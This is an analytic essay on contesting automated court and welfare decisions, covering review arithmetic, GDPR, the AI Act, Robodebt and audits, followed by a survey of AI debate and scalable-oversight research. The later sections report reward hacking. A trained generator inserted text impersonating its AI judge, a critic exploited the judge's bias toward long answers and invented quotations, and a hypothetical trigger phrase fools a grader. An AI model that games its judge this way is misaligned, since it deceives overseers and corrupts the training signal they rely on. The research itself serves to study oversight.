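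The system is right in 98% of all cases but in only 83% of the challenged ones (4,900 of 5,900). Because the people who complained picked out the doubtful cases, a reviewer has to be more than about 83% accurate on those cases, rather than 98%, to improve on the system's decisions.

Human reviewers may not always reach 83%. The federal judges in the choice-of-law experiment were right about 72% of the time. Reviewers with that accuracy would correct 720 wrong decisions but make 1,372 correct ones wrong. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reviewers, because those judges had no complaints to guide them to possible errors. Still, a court can't assume that adding human review improves its decisions.

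Reviewers may also repeat the system's mistakes. A second copy of the same model would probably misread the same clause, and a person who trusts the system may approve whatever it decided. If a deferential reviewer corrects only 40% of the wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 1% of the right ones, the net gain falls from 705 correct decisions to 351.

An AI reviewer that reads only the homeowner's complaint could make the opposite mistake and accept it too easily, so the contractor should be able to respond to the complaint.

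### What changes as the system gets better

Suppose the system improves until only 100 of its 100,000 decisions are wrong, and people challenge at the same rates as before. The reviewer now sees 50 wrong decisions and 4,995 right ones. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time corrects about 48 wrong decisions and wrongly overturns about 250 right ones. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

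So an ordinary review, like argument before the decision, can do more harm than good when the system is very accurate. The court could keep the right to challenge and limit this harm by telling reviewers to change a decision only when the challenger shows a clear mistake, such as a message that the system attributed to the wrong person. If reviewers then correct 60% of the wrong decisions and wrongly change one in 1,000 of the right ones, they fix 30 errors and introduce 5.

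### When wronged people do not complain

The example assumed that half of the people with wrong decisions would challenge them. The result depends heavily on that assumption. With 2,000 wrong decisions and a 95% reviewer:

| Wrong decisions challenged | Right decisions challenged | Change in errors | Break-even reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | −705 | 83.1% |
| 20% | 5% | −135 | 92.5% |
| 10% | 5% | +55 | 96.1% |
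| 50% | 20% | +30 | 95.1% |

This reviewer helps only if people who received wrong decisions are at least about 2.6 times as likely to complain as people who received right ones. The last row shows what might happen if AI made complaints take almost no effort to write. More people would probably send good complaints, but more would also send bad ones.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, 58.6% of the refusals that reached a hearing were reversed, but only 3.3% of all refusals were, which implies that only about 6% reached a hearing. The high success rate suggests that the people who appealed often had good cases, although some may have won with new evidence. We can infer almost nothing from it about the other 94%, who may have accepted a correct decision or been too ill to fight a wrong one.

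Some groups will probably also complain less often than others. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that people with more money and experience will be more likely to appeal, and that appeals need not track the machine's errors. Suppose 1,000 of the wrong decisions affect people with lawyers, of whom 80% complain, and the other 1,000 affect people without lawyers, of whom 20% complain. There are still 1,000 valid complaints, and the reviewer still corrects 950 of the decisions. But 240 people with lawyers and 810 without are left with wrong decisions, so the share of errors affecting people without lawyers rises from 50% to 77%.

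So a right to challenge can make a system both more accurate and less equal. The court could reduce this inequality by sending each losing party a short form with the decision, or by having someone call people who are unlikely to write.

### What the law lets people challenge

European law already gives people some rights against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or the law authorises them (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*).

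Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. An automated small-claims court would probably rely on a law, so the homeowner's rights would depend on how well the legislature wrote it.

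A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a machine produce a score and a human announce the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from a German credit agency. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. This reasoning suggests that Article 22 would still apply if a judge signed whatever a machine drafted.

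In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. She had reason to suspect a mistake, since her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it, as its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports.

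CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, but does not have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that some of this information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, but not to a review, for people affected by systems that assist a human decision-maker. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, but only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers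 right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough to support a challenge.

Annex III includes AI that helps courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a system that drafts small-claims decisions, which is close to the kitchen case. A system that only transcribes hearings is outside the category. A recital to the Act states that final judicial decisions must remain a human activity, so the fully automated court in the kitchen case would conflict with the Act's stated aims.

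Article 86 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Since Article 86 depends on that classification, it probably has little practical effect yet. Some older systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

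The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions while keeping the right to challenge them. Its rules replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and have been in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

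None of these rights depends on how accurate the system is. A lender whose model is right 99.9% of the time has the same duties under Article 22 as one whose model is right 70% of the time. That makes sense, because a person has to bring a challenge before anyone can know whether the system got her case right. But the laws also don't specify how accurate the human reviewer must be, and the arithmetic above shows that the reviewer's accuracy matters at least as much as the system's.

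### How much a right to contest should spell out

A right to "contest" a decision could mean anything from a web form to a new trial. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should adopt such a right alongside system-wide regulation, and they describe four basic designs. A law can set precise rules in advance or a general standard for someone to interpret later. It can also concentrate on procedure, or give people a substantive right to a particular result. Four existing systems illustrate the combinations:

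| | Mainly procedure | Substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | U.S. copyright takedown notices | U.S. credit card billing disputes |
| General standard | The GDPR's right to contest | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

Precise rules can help ordinary people challenge credit card errors. A cardholder has 60 days to report an error in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The cardholder doesn't need to know any law or pay first.

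The GDPR's right to contest has no comparable timetable. A general standard can cover more kinds of decision, from loans to school places, but it lets the organisation decide what a challenge involves until a court intervenes. Precise rules seem better for small claims, where people often have no lawyer. The homeowner is more likely to complain if she knows she has 30 days, a named office must answer, and nobody will collect the $3,000 before then.

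### Why a challenge needs an explanation

Even the best procedure doesn't help someone who doesn't know what went wrong. If the court tells the homeowner only that she lost, she may write three pages about the quality of the tiling when the decision depended on one text message. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, ask what sort of explanation would let people challenge AI used in courts and focus on three choices.

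One choice is between general explanations, which describe how the system works or how often it is right, and specific ones, which give its reasons in a particular case. ADELE, a system developed to help judges in Italy and Bulgaria analyse case law and predict outcomes, gives general explanations and can't show how it reached a particular prediction. Brazil's INACIA gives specific reasons for its assessment of each case. Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer specific explanations, with good reason. The homeowner can't do much with an accuracy figure, but if the court tells her that it read "OK, that works" as an order, she can point to the message about the tiles.

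A harder choice is whether the explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the decision. Many methods only approximate a faithful explanation. LIME, for example, makes small changes to the input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Several plausible explanations can fit the same decision and contradict one another. A language model could similarly write a sensible reason for a decision that depended on something else, such as the contractor's record of winning.

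Some philosophers think the reasons given for a decision only need to be plausible, since human judges also have motives their opinions don't mention, and litigants still contest those opinions. Metikoš and van Domselaar reply that explanations that don't reflect how a decision was actually made could leave repeated errors in place while making people feel better about them.

I think both sides are partly right. If the homeowner can show that the stated reason is wrong, a reviewer who decides her case afresh doesn't need to know why the system erred. But if the system favours contractors who have won before, and every explanation mentions a text message instead, reviewers could correct hundreds of decisions without finding the cause.

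The last choice is whether to use a simpler model that people can interpret directly, even if it is less accurate. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but that strictly requiring it might rule out large language models altogether. They suggest that people's ability to challenge a system effectively may make up for some lost accuracy.

A simpler, less accurate model could end with fewer errors after review, within limits. In the earlier example, the system started with 2,000 errors and had 1,295 after review. Suppose a simpler model is right only 97% of the time, but its clear explanations lead 70% of the people who receive wrong decisions to complain, instead of 50%. It starts with 3,000 errors and ends with about 1,250, slightly fewer than the more accurate model. If the simpler model were right only 96% of the time, it would end with 1,580.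 No experiment shows that better explanations would increase complaints this much, so the argument is still speculative.

An explanation needs to tell the homeowner, in ordinary language, which facts counted against her. She doesn't need to audit a neural network, which critics point out most litigants and lawyers can't do.

### Robodebt and the belief that a rule was reliable

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how successful challenges can fail to stop a repeated error, and how a government can go on believing in a method that doesn't work. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, and was inaccurate, so it isn't evidence about what people need from a system that is right nearly every time.

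Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared the earnings people had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person gave no further details, the system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and used that average to calculate a debt.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no earnings while she receives benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is $26,000. The averaging rule assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have been overpaid. The rule works for people with a steady wage but fails for those with irregular work, who are the most likely to move on and off benefits.

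The scheme also shifted the burden of proof. Officials had previously done more to check earnings themselves, for example by asking employers. Now the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Shin's arbitrator puts that burden on the party who can more easily get the proof. Robodebt did nearly the reverse, since the government could demand records from employers and banks, while a former café worker might not know whether the café still existed.

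Some recipients appealed and won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. He and other members ruled the same way in later cases. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling would have been public and more influential. It accepted the results for those individuals but kept applying the rule to everyone else.

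The government did not stop relying solely on averages until November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that her debt was invalid. In 2021, a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Metikoš and van Domselaar cite Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as warnings that cases that look easy to automate can produce large-scale injustice. In the Dutch case, according to Prajescu and Confalonieri, an algorithm was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality.

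In Australia, the people who challenged their debts did find the error, but the agency did not connect their cases to the rule behind the debts. When someone paid without objecting, it looked like confirmation that the debt was real, even if she paid because she was frightened or had lost her payslips, while a win at the tribunal looked like an exception. An agency that interprets its results this way can keep believing it is accurate whatever happens.

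A court using an AI system that is usually right could easily overlook a common cause behind its errors. To find it, the court would have to record why each challenge succeeded and give someone the duty to look for related errors. Suppose 600 of the system's 2,000 errors come from misreading one standard clause, and half of the people affected complain. Three hundred complaints about the same clause should be enough to expose the cause, and the court could then reopen all 600 cases, including those of people who never complained. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes the general point that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system.

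### Audits instead of appeals

A court could also look for errors without waiting for complaints, by thoroughly investigating a random sample of decisions each year and publishing the results. Psyche prefers mandatory audits of this kind to individual appeals because they don't depend on who has the money or confidence to complain.

Caputo proposes a similar arrangement for U.S. agencies, which reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Judges would check that an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and would defer to agencies that had. One evaluation could cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. Each agency would also keep a file on how it tested and updated its models, and an important enough update would require new procedure. This is useful because an accuracy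 figure measured before an update may not hold afterward.

An audit can find errors that nobody would report. If a benefits office wrongly pays someone, that person has no reason to appeal, so appeals reveal only the wrongful refusals. An audit can also find errors that the people affected don't know about.

A random audit can miss errors concentrated in rare kinds of case. If an auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 decisions and finds 20 errors, the court can be fairly confident that the overall error rate is between about 1% and 3%. But suppose 500 of the decisions concern contracts that the parties changed orally, and the system gets 40% of those wrong. The sample will contain about five such cases, two of them wrong, so the auditor will probably not see a pattern. If half of the 200 people affected complain, the court will receive 100 complaints about the same kind of case. The auditor could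 deliberately sample more cases involving oral changes, but only if someone already suspected a problem with them.

An audit also needs a way to find out what the right decision was. An auditor who only rereads the homeowner's file won't learn about her brother, and may mark a wrong decision as correct. An audit of Robodebt that checked only whether the computer had divided by 26 correctly would have found almost no errors, and if judges had deferred to that audit, it would have protected the scheme. To measure whether decisions match what happened, auditors have to ask the people involved, which amounts to holding hearings for a sample of cases.

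If an auditor checks one decision in 100, each wronged person has a 1% chance of having the error noticed. That may be enough to improve the system, but the homeowner still owes $3,000 she shouldn't have to pay. Kaminski and Urban are right to want individual challenges as well as system-wide oversight, because a challenge lets her contest the error in her own case.

*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, an organisation of welfare recipients could have challenged the averaging rule itself in 2017, without having to find one person after another willing to go to a tribunal. An essay on Verfassungsblog points out that the GDPR, by contrast, gives individuals only the rights they need over their own data.

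Audits can also make up for the main weakness of appeals, which is that some people never bring them. In the original example, 94,100 decisions go unchallenged and 1,000 of those are wrong. An auditor who investigates 1,000 of the unchallenged decisions should find about 11 errors. The court could then estimate how many wronged people had stayed silent, and the auditor could ask the people affected by those 11 errors why they had not appealed.

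## What AI debate experiments show about accurate judges

Courts rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, so they can't count how often argument corrects a judge and how often it misleads one. Researchers who study AI debate can, because they use questions whose answers they already know. In a debate, AI systems argue opposing positions, or one criticises another's answer, before a judge. The purpose is to supervise AI systems rather than settle disputes, but the experiments also test the redundancy argument's premise that a good enough judge decides just as well without advocates.

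### Why debate starts from a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't easily check. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making statements for the judge to read.
4. A human judge decides which of them wins.

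Training rewards each system for winning debates against the other. After training, a system can answer questions without debating, because the debates have already shaped its answers.

For example, an AI system might report that a company's 400 pages of accounts contain no unexplained payments. The person who asked can't read them all. An opponent can refute a false report by pointing to one such payment anywhere in the accounts, say on page 212, and the person only has to read that page. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win. At every Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

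The claim may fail if a false argument is so long or intricate that nobody can find the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the original proposal, a judge could treat a debater's failure to refute an argument as good evidence for it, which would be a mistake here. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) does not establish how often this happens in practice and leaves that to later work on harder questions.

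AI debate is designed for a judge who is weaker than the debaters. A judge who could read and understand all the evidence would not need an opponent to point out the relevant page. For a judge that is already accurate, the questions are whether debate still adds anything and whether the judge stays accurate when debaters learn how to persuade it.

### When the judge could not see the text

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. They usually used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. As the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had not. The debaters could quote from it, and the judge knew the quotations were genuine. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong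 one.

The results depended on the debaters. When people debated for only one or two turns, judges did not become significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters and a judge who could take part, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models could help weaker judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then reported the first significant gain from training models to debate.

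These gains aren't evidence against the redundancy argument when the judge has a complete record, because the debaters may have helped mainly by supplying passages from the story, much as the homeowner helps by mentioning her brother.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate both with and without an information gap between debaters and judges. They used nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four models as judges. When only the debaters could read the source article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But judges did best when they were given the article themselves. If a judge can read the file, providing it seems better than having advocates quote from it.

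On text questions with no hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Debate may work best for judges of middling ability. The weakest judge probably couldn't follow the arguments. The strongest was the same model as the debaters, so it had nothing to learn from them. These are old models, though, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that their training had prepared them to answer questions rather than to judge debates.

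Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In a fairer version, the consultant chose which answer to defend, and judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much more likely to reject a wrong choice but somewhat less likely to accept a right one. Whether the opponent helps overall depends on how often the stronger model is wrong.

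### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed and why. After further exchanges between proposer and critic, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles all had answers that a computer could check.

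Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. Plain accuracy can make a judge that accepts every solution look better than it is. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, such a judge is right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378 because it never identifies a wrong one.

Debate helped in three of the five model pairings. The table shows the change from consultancy to debate in percentage points. Its last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in cases it judged correctly.

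| Debater / judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +7.6 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +10.8 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +10.9 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.3 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.6 | 67% → 53% |

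The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant and the changes in the other two are not. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked whether the critic's objection was right. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what it had read. Because these two differences occurred together, the five pairings can't show which one matters more.

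The need for a critic more accurate than the judge makes it harder to justify advocates before a very accurate judge. If the judge is right 99% of the time, the critic would have to be right even more often, and a court with such a critic could let it decide the case instead. In principle, a less accurate critic could still help by showing the judge where to look. But the judge would have to follow up good objections and ignore bad ones, and there is some evidence that these judges did not. In the successful pairings, each judge's score ended up within three points of its critic's, as if the judge had mostly adopted the critic's opinion.

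*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same researchers (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strengthens this suspicion. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and the researchers conclude that the judge was probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view. The critic tends to make mistakes on harder questions, which accounts for some of the gap. But the high rates of checking in the table don't rule out rubber-stamping, because they cover only the cases that the judge got right.

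The post also adds mathematics problems, which bring the total to five successes in eight pairings. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw the proposed solution with no argument. Consultancy lowered the judge's score, while debate left it almost unchanged. The redundancy argument compares advocates with no advocates, so this result supports it. In the other successful pairings, debate also beat the solution alone. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, scored 0.719 with the solution alone and 0.906 after a debate.

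Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings of the original experiment, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. A single independent critique would therefore have been enough, with fewer resources.

One reader of the post objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the method amounts to giving the judge a structured assistant. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version is not adversarial, so their experiment is better evidence for second opinions than for opposing advocates.

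### Whether the debaters should try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a collaborative method on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative method, the models looked for the premise or step on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the final answer.

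| What the judge received | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

All three kinds of help were much better than none, as the break-even rule predicts. When a judge starts out right only 19.6% of the time, argument improves accuracy unless it makes the judge more than four times as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. But a judge who tossed a coin between the two models' answers would have been right 50% of the time. The debates helped by narrowing the choice to two answers, but the judges then picked between them no better than chance.

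In the collaborative version, the models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges went along with them at least 99.5% of the time. When both models settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, that judge almost never corrected it.

Debate did better than the collaborative method with stronger judges, but not with the weakest. When Jiang and colleagues grouped judges by how well they did unaided, the collaborative method was ahead by 6.3 points with the weakest group, while debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. They suggest that a capable judge can learn something from opposing arguments. These differences are small and come from one pair of debaters, and even the strongest judge was GPT-4, an old model. The result is a reason to doubt that better judges always benefit less from debate, but it doesn't show whether debate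 helps a judge that is right nearly every time.

The collaborative method also assumes that both models are trying to reach the right answer, so it suits what Thibaut and Walker called disputes about truth, but not the kitchen case, where whoever concedes loses $3,000.

### Judges who start with an opinion

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had the same judges choose between two statements before and after a debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, each with one true and one false. For example, a judge who believed that supersonic aircraft had never existed would tend to choose the false statements about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words.

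The study included 507 people, divided among debate, consultancy and several other procedures. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is large, but the judges in that group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it.

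Most of the AI judges began with much higher accuracy, and their results varied. For a debate to raise accuracy, its chance of correcting a wrong view divided by its chance of overturning a right one must exceed the number in the last column, which comes from the break-even rule.

| Judge | Before | After | p-value | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 | 2.6 |
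| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.2's rose after the debates and Claude's fell. To produce these changes, the debates must have corrected at least 37% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers and spoiled at least 7% of Claude's right ones. Claude's fall is not statistically significant, so it may be chance. Still, a judge's initial accuracy isn't enough to predict whether argument will help, because how well the judge tells good arguments from bad ones matters too.

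None of these judges was as accurate as the system in the kitchen case. For a judge that is initially right 99% of the time, the ratio needed is 99, and no experiment has shown debaters achieving a ratio close to that. Carro and colleagues think the AI judges had little to gain because the relevant facts were probably in their training data. If that explanation is right, the humans' improvement again came from learning new facts from the debates, not from the testing of reasoning.

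Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. Fuller and Randall's defence of advocacy implies that hearing both sides should weaken such a prejudice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, as predicted, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, so the debate seems to have reinforced its false belief. These judges may have been following instructions rather than weighing evidence, because the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons.

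### When it would be better to defer

When the AI system is more accurate than its human judge, the judge could simply accept its answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that an oversight method should have to beat this strategy. In a preliminary experiment, they gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could consult it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly lower. People who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

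Those people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, judges who read the collaborative discussions would also have done slightly better by always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair, which was right 64.6% of the time on average.

Someone who always defers to the model catches none of its mistakes, whether it is wrong 25% of the time or has learned to mislead people about one subject. The case for debate is strongest when the model's mistakes are serious, or when nobody is sure how accurate it is.

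### When training searches for the judge's mistakes

The judges in the recent experiments faced debaters who had not learned from the judges' decisions. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how well the judge will do once a system starts training against it.

A judge might mark mathematics solutions correctly 99% of the time but always accept one that ends with the words "the examiner has confirmed this result". If only one solution in 1,000 contains those words, the flaw hardly affects the judge's accuracy. But a model trained on the judge's marks gets full marks whenever it uses the words, so training makes them more common. Eventually every solution contains them and the judge accepts everything. The judge has not changed, but its marks no longer separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a trained system exploits its judge's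 errors to score well without doing the task well.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's marks serve as the reward for training. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not learn during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

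In the version without a critic, the generator wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

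Without the critic, the generator's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts matched the right answers less and less closely.

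With the critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's marks and training on the truth (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain is modest, but Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, since nobody could tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

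A better judge would probably resist exploitation for longer. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the generator learned to exploit it faster. With this weaker judge, letting the generator reply to the critic helped, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add little for capable judges, but it also shows that the value of rebuttals depends on the judge and on whether the debaters are still learning.

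A judge's accuracy may delay exploitation without preventing it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed judge, "no matter how intelligent", unless something counteracts it. They tested this hypothesis only on judges that were far from perfect. If it is right, the redundancy argument fails wherever people or systems can practise against the judge. A contractor's software could try thousands of versions of a claim on a copy of the court's model before filing one. An opponent who points out the trick might then be useful even if the model had scored 99% on ordinary claims.

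### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by requiring criticisms to be between 50 and 150 words long. They think that, with current models, a critic will usually exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

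Even with the 150-word limit, the critic used bold text and complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems. It invented quotations when facing the weakened judge. Some of these critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, but they behaved the same way because training rewarded them only when the judge rejected the solution. The limit may also be too short to explain a subtle mistake.

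Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026, with a less reassuring result. Debate training made the generator's answers more accurate, but it also made exploitation of the judge worse, because the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems were easier and the starting model could already solve most of them, which they think led Wells and others to limit how long the model could reason. This may explain the different results, but nobody has yet run the two designs on the same problems, so it is not yet safe to assume that adding a critic keeps a judge accurate.

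It is also unclear whether the critic has to keep learning. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic. But they also cite work by Gould and others, who simulated training by selecting the best of several attempts and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

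A debater has no client, although Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare their critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney". In their experiment, the generator and the critic are the same model in two roles. Neither has rights in the dispute, a grievance when it loses, or a judgment to pay. These experiments are therefore evidence only about how adversarial process makes decisions more accurate, not about whether hearings make people accept decisions or whether a court owes someone a hearing.

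Even there, the comparison is incomplete because, unlike the homeowner, the debaters in most of the recent experiments had no private knowledge of events. The QuALITY experiments came closer, because the judge depended on the debaters for facts, but both debaters had read the same story and neither could forge a quotation.

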